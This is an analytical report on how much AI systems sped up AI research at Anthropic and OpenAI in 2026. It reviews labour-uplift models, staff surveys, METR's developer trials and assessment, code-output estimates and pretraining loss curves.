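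Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into two existing models, assuming it carries over to leading companies' research. In the AI Futures Model, the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a fully automated company could sustain an acceleration without more compute under most plausible assumptions. If a third of its research spending still went to people, it could do so only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

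TasteVal is good evidence against the lowest caps and against a compute-only model of research, but it is too narrow to show that better experiments could make up for several years of missing chips.

### The uplift that doubles the overall pace

Companies and forecasters more often discuss a different target, the labour uplift that would double the overall pace of AI progress while compute keeps growing as before. Their estimates show how much the choice of research model matters:

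| Source | Labour uplift that doubles the overall pace | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | about 5 | Labour exponent of 0.55, algorithms supply two thirds of progress |
| AI Futures Model, as Redwood understands it | about 8 | A more detailed model of research |
| Cotra | 4 to 9, rising to about 10 | Labour exponent of about 0.5, plus ideas getting harder to find |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | perhaps 40 | Ten times the uplift reported in a staff survey |

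The first three agree fairly well. Redwood's alternative exponents would give 3.7 and 21. A CES formula with equal weights and *ρ* of −0.2 gives 7.7, close to the AI Futures figure.

Cotra assumes that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast and that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. The required uplift in research labour is then the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because several months of faster progress will have used up easy ideas, and calls the figure very uncertain.

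Her adjustment is small compared with what the Jones model implies. With equal exponents and the old trend used above, an uplift that starts at 6.3 would have to reach 10 after about two months. Either the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly than the fitted model suggests, or the speedup began gradually and has used up fewer ideas.

Anthropic's figure is the outlier. The company wrote that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the one it observed, which its staff survey had suggested was about 4x. The resulting uplift of about 40x would fit Redwood's formula only if the labour exponent were about 0.25, below even Redwood's lowest alternative. Redwood doubts the claim, but suggests that if the survey mostly captured a general impression of usefulness, an answer of 40x might correspond to a much smaller true uplift.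 Anthropic had not published the model behind its estimate, so the figure is weak evidence that labour matters so little.

A compute slowdown would raise all of these thresholds. If compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year without AI, doubling the overall pace requires an uplift of about 8.6 under Redwood's exponents. If growth in training compute then fell to 1.49x a year, the uplift needed at the start would rise to about 13, not counting the effect of any shortage of experiment compute.

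## Measurements of how much AI speeds up researchers

Under Redwood Research's exponents, researchers would need a labour uplift of about 3.2x at the start to offset the main-case slowdown. It is hard to tell whether they already have it, because no AI company keeps a second research staff working without AI for comparison. The evidence comes from staff estimates of their own gains, trials that time software developers with and without AI, and the amount of code a company produces. Estimates from these sources for spring 2026 range from about 1.5x to 4x.

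### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic has surveyed its technical staff several times, and the gains they report have risen steeply:

| Date | Models | People asked | Reported gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude models of the time | 132 | 1.5x |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | fewer than 20 | median 2x, mean over 3x |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | median 2x, mean 2.5x |
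| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | about 130 | geometric mean about 4x |
| Autumn 2026 | Internal models | not given | about 12x |

The rows do not form a clean trend, because Anthropic asked different groups and summarised their answers in different ways. wunan points out in *wunan's Shortform* that the Opus 4.5 figures come from heavy users, and suspects they are inflated.

For Opus 4.6, the answers ranged from a 30% to a 700% productivity gain, with a mean of 152%. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes these figures from the model's system card, the document on abilities and safety that Anthropic publishes with a new model. A gain of 152% means 2.52 times the original productivity. The median of 2x is a better guide to the typical answer than the mean, because in a group of 16, one person who answers 8x instead of 2x raises the mean by almost 0.4.

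The Mythos figure is a geometric mean of answers to a poll on Slack, the company's chat system. A geometric mean gives less weight to a few very high answers than an ordinary mean does, so the actual rise since Opus 4.6 is probably larger than the reported rise from 2.5x to 4x.

The figure of 12x is much weaker evidence. Cotra describes it as informal self-reports from Anthropic staff about the company's internal models, and doesn't say what they were asked or how many responded. She notes that it is surprisingly close to her own very uncertain estimate of about 10x.

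### What the staff were estimating

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the question as being about productivity uplift "relative to zero AI assistance". Someone could answer it by imagining last week's tasks without AI, by comparing the value of their work with and without AI, or by estimating how much faster they would have to do everything to manage without it, which is the only one of the three that measures labour uplift.

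Most people probably chose the first reading. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would take without AI, and Anthropic refers to productivity uplift "on individual tasks". Kwa calls the 4x a gain in output, which is a different reading. The Opus 4.6 and 12x figures are just as ambiguous, and none of the three directly measures labour uplift.

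A separate survey of 18 people from the same staff suggests a smaller gain. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Respondents said the model had trouble managing ambiguous week-long tasks, checking its work and judging what was worth doing. A model with those weaknesses could still make people several times faster at writing code, but it would speed up the rest of their research much less.

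Anthropic also investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person specified. Anthropic investigated only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody reported.

### METR's criticism of the survey evidence

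Anthropic relied mainly on the 16 people in the Opus 4.6 survey to conclude that the model could not automate AI research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use. It thought the survey provided little evidence either way.

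Their detailed objections concern a question about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Staff read on the survey form that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Both could have encouraged staff to understate the model's abilities.

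Five participants at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted only those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

These flaws would tend to make the model look less capable, whereas people tend to overstate how much AI helps their own productivity. We therefore can't tell from the wording of one question how far off the 152% is. But two of METR's objections also apply to the productivity figures. Only 16 people responded, and METR's own experiments had led it to doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their work.

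### Controlled trials with software developers

METR ran the first of those experiments between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

Much better tools have since replaced the ones in that trial, so the trial is now more useful for checking self-reports than for measuring speedup. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80. They overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overstated theirs by the same factor, their estimates would fall from 4x to 2.7x for Mythos and from 2.5x to 1.7x for Opus 4.6.

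That correction is only a rough guide. Nobody has shown that the error stays proportional as the gains grow, and Kwa attributes part of the error to the developers' inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff do not share.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first trial:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Interval | Equivalent speed |
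|---|---|---|---|
| 10 developers from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22x |
| 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04x |

Both intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it, so the trial could not record that tenfold speedup.

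Other problems make the result harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some developers started a second task while an AI agent worked on the first, so the time they recorded for each task was unreliable. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR didn't allow AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data to see whether some gains were large even though the averages were small. The speedup was 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained the most. The measured speedup was therefore modest even where developers expected a large one, but the reanalysis could not include tasks they never submitted.

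The trials are good evidence that self-reports can be badly wrong, even about whether AI helps. But they are weak evidence against a large uplift at Anthropic in 2026, because the second trial used tools that predate Mythos Preview and its participants were maintaining open-source software, not designing AI models.

### Tasks people would otherwise have skipped

Trials can miss the tasks that AI speeds up most. Survey respondents can give those tasks too much weight, because they count all the hours a minor task would have taken by hand as time saved.

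METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without it. AI does not speed up the other 36 hours of work. Doing the whole week's work by hand would take 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the researcher could truthfully report a speedup of 3.9x.

Without AI, though, the researcher would not have spent 120 hours on the website. If the website is worth as much to the project as 6 hours of ordinary work, the researcher has produced 42 hours' worth of value in 40 hours, a gain of only 1.05x.

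If people spend their time sensibly, such tasks must have some minimum value. Kwa reasons that if AI makes someone 25 times faster at writing a minor piece of code, and they choose to write it, the amount they could write by hand in an hour must be worth at least 1/25 as much as an hour of ordinary coding. Because this minimum is low, a lot of extra code could add very little value.

These tasks were already common at Anthropic in 2025. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* covers the August survey, in which staff said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. Some of that work may have been valuable, such as experiments that were previously too much work to program. Questions about speed don't measure this benefit, so the answers need not always overstate the value of AI.

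METR tried to measure the difference between gains in speed and gains in value with a survey, conducted between February and April 2026, of 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median reported gain was 3x in speed and between 1.4x and 2x in value, depending on how the question was worded.

If Anthropic's staff were thinking about speed and the same gap between speed and value applied to them, their 4x would correspond to a 1.9x to 2.7x gain in value, and the later 12x to a 5.6x to 8x gain. This adjustment is crude because the two groups do different work, but it shows how much estimates could depend on whether people are asked about speed or value.

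The answers about value could also be too high. Seven people reported a value gain of at least 10x on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the lowest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

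### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's essay about the Mythos survey, estimated in April 2026 that Anthropic's labour uplift was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. Greenblatt had estimated the uplift from Opus 4.5 at about 1.3x.

Unlike the surveys, this estimate is explicitly for labour uplift. But Greenblatt called it a low-confidence, low-precision guess, and the essay gives no calculation for it. Greenblatt also thought that well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the question in some detail would put the uplift closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

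Forecasts depend heavily on whether the speedup is 1.55x or 4x. Greenblatt's median forecast for the full automation of coding was four years away, but it would have dropped to about 1.3 years if the 4x had proved to be a true labour uplift. Most of that change would have come from learning that existing AI was more capable than Greenblatt had thought, rather than from the resulting faster research.

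Greenblatt's estimate probably became too low within months. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up overall progress by 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, while METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found roughly a doubling, most of it probably due to AI. Better models were released between the estimate and the assessment, so the assessment does not show that the 1.55x estimate was wrong for April.

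### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code people write. In the second quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic contributor merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which published the figure, warns that it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

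Kwa's simplest model treats research output as a combination of code and everything else:

*U* = *M*^*β*

Here *U* is labour uplift, *M* is the growth in code and *β* is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If *M* is 8, *β* is 0.5 and AI does not speed up any other work, *U* is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

The uplift depends heavily on the share of time. Kwa used 50% because most of the people asked found it reasonable, but was quite unsure of it. The uplift would be only 1.9x at a share of 30%, and 4.3x at 70%.

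This model also assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If it cannot, the other work should limit the gain. Kwa therefore turned to a CES formula like the one earlier for labour and compute, this time with coding and other work as the inputs:

*U* = [*β* *g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

*g* is how many times faster AI makes each hour of coding, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. A low *σ* means that other work strongly limits the gain. Nobody outside the company knows *g*, but for each *σ* only one value of *g* is consistent with eight times the code:

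| Elasticity *σ* | Speedup of each coding hour | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well extra code substitutes for other work. When other work limits progress, researchers move their time into it and spend less time coding. They can then produce eight times the code only if AI has made coding enormously faster, which frees many hours for the other work. When extra code is a good substitute for other work, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup produces the same amount of code. The two effects almost cancel when code output has grown about 7.4-fold, which happens to be close to the eightfold increase considered here.

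In the most extreme case, where code is useless without a matching amount of other work, code output could only have doubled. This is because researchers who spent half their time on other work could at most double that work by doing it full-time. Anthropic's eightfold increase would be impossible in this case. Kwa also rules out an elasticity much below 0.5, because it would mean that researchers had almost stopped coding.

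The calculation assumes that researchers divide their time to make research go as fast as possible. If they write extra code because it has become fun, or because managers like to see it, the amount of code is no longer a reliable measure of progress. The calculation also covers everyone who contributes code, so if the largest gains were in work on commercial products, the uplift in research would be smaller than calculated.

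Kwa then allowed for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. If researchers used to spend 70% of their coding time on unimportant code, AI might make that code 13.8 times faster to write and the important code only 2.4 times faster. In that case, the uplift falls to 2.39. Across the shares Kwa considers plausible, it falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

AI may also write more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers with suitable data wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much useful code and reduces the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

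Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. In late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, code per person was already 2.5 times its old level. It rose to 5.8 times the old level in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, although the newer models seemed little wordier than the older ones.

Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one statistic. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as human code and about half of it has very little value, researchers have only about 2.5 times as much useful code as before. In Kwa's simplest model, that gives an uplift of about 1.6, nearly the same as Greenblatt's estimate.

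The result could also be too low. If AI made all the other work just 1.3 times faster, the simplest estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5x for coding tools alone. The argument gives good reason to think the uplift was above 1.5x by mid-2026, but a more precise figure depends on how much of the new code was useful, which outsiders cannot check.

### What a better survey would ask

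Anthropic could settle much of the disagreement by defining the quantity it wants people to estimate. In one survey question, METR asked how many months people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Someone who built a trivial website would have to count its value, not the hours it would have taken to build by hand. To measure labour uplift across a company, a survey could use the definition of labour uplift as the question.

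METR also asked how many copies of a respondent, working without AI, a team would need to replace that person. This measures extra staff rather than time, and the answers should be higher than for the question about months because copies have to coordinate, but METR found no clear difference. Answers to a third question, about the share of value that would remain without AI, should have matched those about months but did not. People struggle to imagine their work without AI even when the questions are carefully worded.

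Greenblatt would therefore rather hear from a few employees who understand the definitions and have thought about AI forecasting than from an unbiased sample of the staff. METR recommends asking managers or productivity specialists, who may judge other people's gains more accurately than people judge their own. Both would prefer more detail about how a company ran its survey, and Greenblatt suggests that an outside organisation run the surveys the same way at every company. METR also wants to survey the same people again in later years and compare their predictions with their later reports.

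An individual researcher's speedup is only part of the company's, because it leaves out research that AI systems carry out on their own and changes in how teams divide their work.

METR also asked people how much of their salary they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29%, which seems broadly consistent with a large benefit. But salaried employees do not receive most of the value of their extra work, and respondents did not have to give up any pay. METR suggests making the choice real by asking people or their employers how much they would need to be paid to lose the tools for a month, then taking the tools away from some of them.

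## Measurements of the overall pace of AI progress in 2026

Researchers' estimates of their own speedup vary widely, but the models they produce are another source of evidence. If AI has greatly sped up research, new models should be improving faster than they used to. METR checked this at Anthropic using the company's internal test scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published records of how well their models predict text.

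These records measure the overall pace of progress, which extra staff, more chips or one good idea can increase without any help from AI. It is therefore easier to establish how fast models are improving than how much of the improvement is due to AI.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

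Outsiders rarely see this much of a leading developer's research. METR's list of the material, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes training compute in each research area, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. It also includes figures on reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which tracks performance on tasks with checkable answers. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before:

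| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| The same scores under other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2x, with 1.3x or 3x unsurprising |

Anthropic's models are improving about 1.9x as fast as before, so they gain in one year roughly what used to take two. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent slope on METR's graph at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15. If AECI has the same scale as Epoch's index, where a tenfold increase in training compute is worth about 15 points, effective compute used to grow about 10x a year and has recently grown about 86x a year. The earlier rate is close to the 12x trend of the main case.

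The judgement of "about 2x" compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and covers only well-specified tasks. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's warning that AECI may not reflect progress on broader, less defined work. Much research is work of this kind.

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, which would make 1.9x too high. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to real progress and could mean 1.4x is too low. Which explanation is right affects how METR's result applies to the whole industry, but the published data are not enough to tell.

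Mowshowitz reports that the estimate rose from about 1.7x, in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to about 1.9x once METR included more recent unreleased models. He thinks that with public models alone, someone could still argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the rate of progress has otherwise stayed the same.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up other developers, which is plausible because a rival could learn a lot from a record of what worked.

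METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. They also include at least one rival explanation. dprkay quotes an Anthropic researcher who thinks a factor other than AI best explains the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted what that factor is.

Mowshowitz takes the redactions as a sign that METR's full case is stronger than the published one. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers outside the company can partly check the AECI estimate, but they must take METR's judgement about causes largely on trust.

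Anthropic's estimates give some support to a research speedup near 2x. In August, the company publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report, which gave a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above 2x. METR calculated a factor of 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators.

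A small difference in the estimate matters because Anthropic treats a doubling as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From a doubled pace to a 1.7x speedup due to AI

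METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's contribution. METR gave little weight to staff estimates of their own speedup, which reached 12x in informal polls, because people had answered without much thought.

AI Futures, the group behind AI 2027, converts METR's findings into a 1.7x speedup due to AI. Either of two calculations gives roughly this figure. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI alone would raise the pace to 1.72 times the old one. If AI instead accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, the speedup is 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74.

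This 1.7x is an overall pace, so the labour uplift and the algorithmic multiplier behind it would be larger. It also inherits the uncertainty of both of METR's estimates:

| Overall pace | Pace due to AI if it causes 80% of the gain | If it causes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.00 |

The 80% applies to October 2026, not to the whole year since the acceleration began. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the gains of late 2025, when AI tools were weaker. Greenblatt estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 gave a labour uplift of 1.3x, which would raise the overall pace by only about 10% under Redwood's formula. AI could therefore hardly have caused a near-doubling of the pace at the start, though it may account for most of the increase now.

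METR also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks independently. This is consistent with a large speedup, since AI can save researchers a lot of time while people still choose and direct the work. But it makes a share as high as 80% harder to verify, because there is no list of discoveries that AI made by itself.

### The fall in pretraining loss

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning.

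A language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on each token in the text is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it had assigned to that token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 80% gives 0.22. Researchers average the loss over a large sample of text.

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so charts of "log-perplexity" and "loss" show the same thing. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

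Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026 to OpenAI's results on a sample of its own code. The second line is about seven times as steep as the first, with the yearly fall in perplexity going from about 2% to about 14%. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), other ways of fitting the trend give accelerations between fourfold and tenfold.

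Progress during the slow period was very slow. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, though they are almost three years apart. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 is far ahead of GPT-5.2.

Some of the pattern could come from how it was measured. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. The company also acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it. The change in how text is split came well before 2026, so it cannot easily explain a break in February of that year.

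On 4 December, Anthropic published its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to Pachocki, who had proposed that companies use loss to set common limits on AI development. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies measured loss on different text, so the levels of the curves are not comparable.

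### Why a sevenfold faster fall is not a sevenfold multiplier

Converting a fall in loss into growth in effective compute requires knowing how much of the remaining loss is avoidable. Suppose the avoidable part of OpenAI's loss were 0.5, an invented figure, and shrank with compute as it did for Gundlach and colleagues' Transformers (an exponent of −0.093). The old yearly fall of 0.022 would then leave 95.6% of the avoidable loss, which would require 1.6x as much effective compute. The recent yearly fall of 0.156 would leave 68.8%, which would require 56x as much.

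On a logarithmic scale, growth of 1.6x a year is a fifth as fast as the old trend of 12x a year, and growth of 56x a year is about 1.6 times as fast as that trend. In this example, most of the sevenfold acceleration comes from comparing 2026 with a period when OpenAI's pretraining had almost stalled. If the avoidable loss were 1.0 instead, the recent rate would be about 6x a year, below the old trend. The exponent is also uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues measured it on very small models, not on OpenAI's code.

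Loss also falls when a developer trains a larger model with the same methods, so the loss curve alone does not show how much algorithms improved. If effective compute for pretraining grew 56x in a year and training compute grew 4x, algorithms improved 14x, which is a multiplier of 2.4 on an unaided rate of 3x. If training compute grew 10x instead, algorithms improved only 5.6x and the multiplier is 1.6.

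Reinforcement learning causes the opposite problem because it makes models more capable without lowering their pretraining loss, so a forecast based only on loss misses the gain. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model. Their losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. If 15 points correspond to a tenfold increase in compute, this 22-point gap is equivalent to an increase of about 29x.

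This may explain why the capability indexes show no matching break. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) tested public models with METR's capability index. Neither that index nor Epoch's accelerated when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason at length. Progress in that skill could have raised test scores while loss stood still, and better pretraining could have replaced it as the source of some of the gains in 2026.

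The note presents a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. But if the hypothesis is right, the sudden fall in loss partly reflects a change in where OpenAI's progress comes from. An overall pace seven times the previous one would be very hard to reconcile with the test scores.

### More compute for experiments

Tadepalli disputes METR's 80% figure, arguing that Anthropic's researchers also had more compute for experiments. He argues that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half after accounting for that compute.

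If algorithms supply two thirds of progress and training compute grows as before, an overall pace of 1.9 means that algorithms improve about 2.35 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute contribute equally to this, each must speed up research 1.53 times, because 1.53 × 1.53 is 2.35. Under Redwood's formula, that takes about 2.6 times as much experiment compute as the old trend would have provided (2.6 to the power 0.45 is 1.53).

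Even then, AI's share depends on the method of counting. The extra labour alone would raise the overall pace from 1 to 1.35, which is 39% of the increase to 1.9. Removing the extra labour and keeping the compute would also leave a pace of 1.35, so by this method the labour accounts for 61% of the increase. The two shares differ because extra labour adds more when researchers have more chips. If part of the labour came from hiring rather than AI, AI's share would be lower by either method.

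METR, which saw figures for several kinds of training, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown about 4.3x a year on average since 2023, close to Epoch AI's estimate of the recent rate, so there is no obvious break in that trend either. Steady growth in experiment compute cannot explain an acceleration, because researchers already needed that growth to keep up the old pace as ideas got harder to find.

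A three-year average could hide a recent rise, though, and Anthropic could have moved chips into experiments without spending more. METR's statement is about training compute, so it does not fully address Tadepalli's argument. His mechanism probably explains some of the acceleration. It could explain most of it only if Anthropic had well over twice the experiment compute that its old trend implied, and the public figures don't suggest a surplus that large.

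dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5x to 2x a year. METR quotes eleven Anthropic researchers, two of whom mentioned hiring, and one of those two called it the biggest factor. Staff numbers, like chip numbers, have to grow faster than before to speed up progress, but a few exceptional hires could matter more than their share of the headcount.

### A late gain from reinforcement learning

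Capability scores had accelerated once before, and few people credited AI research assistants for it. When the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, the best scores on Epoch's index began rising roughly twice as fast. The online writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, that this acceleration was mainly at OpenAI. Scores for Anthropic's models did not accelerate in this way until late 2025, when their rate of increase also roughly doubled.

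Each company seems to have sped up only once. If AI help had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's speedup may have the same cause as OpenAI's, which was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic adopted this later.

A change of leader can also make an industry appear to accelerate when no company does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows this with revenue. The leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026, while OpenAI had been growing at a fairly steady 3x to 4x and Anthropic at about 10x. The total sped up largely because Anthropic became a larger part of it.

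Epoch AI found some evidence that the first acceleration was concentrated in the skills that reinforcement learning targets. Three of its four measures sped up, but an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual programming tasks, rose at a steady rate. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Other changes happened in the same months, including models using more computing power to answer, so the cause of even the first acceleration is not completely clear.

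nostalgebraist's account fits the timing of Anthropic's break better than an account based only on AI help, since AI tools were probably too weak to double the pace in late 2025. It has more trouble with 2026. Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability but almost no change in loss, as Techkoll reports. If Anthropic's pretraining loss really has fallen faster in 2026, reinforcement learning cannot be the reason for that part of its progress.

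A single late step also implies that the slope should stay constant after the break. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old one, which would fit growing AI help better. The scores are too uncertain to distinguish the two patterns. The most reasonable reading is that reinforcement learning explains much of the start of the acceleration and AI help explains more of its continuation, which is roughly METR's view.

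### Two years of delayed pretraining work

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI's loss curve has a simpler explanation than AI help, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is very close to the bend in METR's fit.

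The same event could explain the later models. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2. A very large training run usually takes three or four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its problems, apply the accumulated ideas and then use chips it had previously been unable to use well. On this view, the later models are the delayed results of research done at an ordinary pace.

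Under METR's fit, loss fell by about 0.12 between February and November 2026. If that fall partly reflects work done in the previous two years, when loss fell by about 0.04, the combined fall is 0.16 over 2.75 years, or about 0.06 a year. That is 2.7 times the slow rate, rather than seven times. The true ratio is probably even lower, because the slow rate includes the stalled years.

Even Pachocki seems to expect AI's main effect to come later. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI had already made pretraining research several times faster by early 2026.

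The best evidence against gw's view comes from Anthropic. Its models' loss kept falling before 2026, and the decline still seems to have sped up, which a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain. But Anthropic's change is less distinct, so it supports a moderate acceleration better than a sevenfold one. Mowshowitz also notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. If loss keeps falling this fast through 2027, a backlog will become an unlikely explanation, because the supply of delayed ideas is limited.

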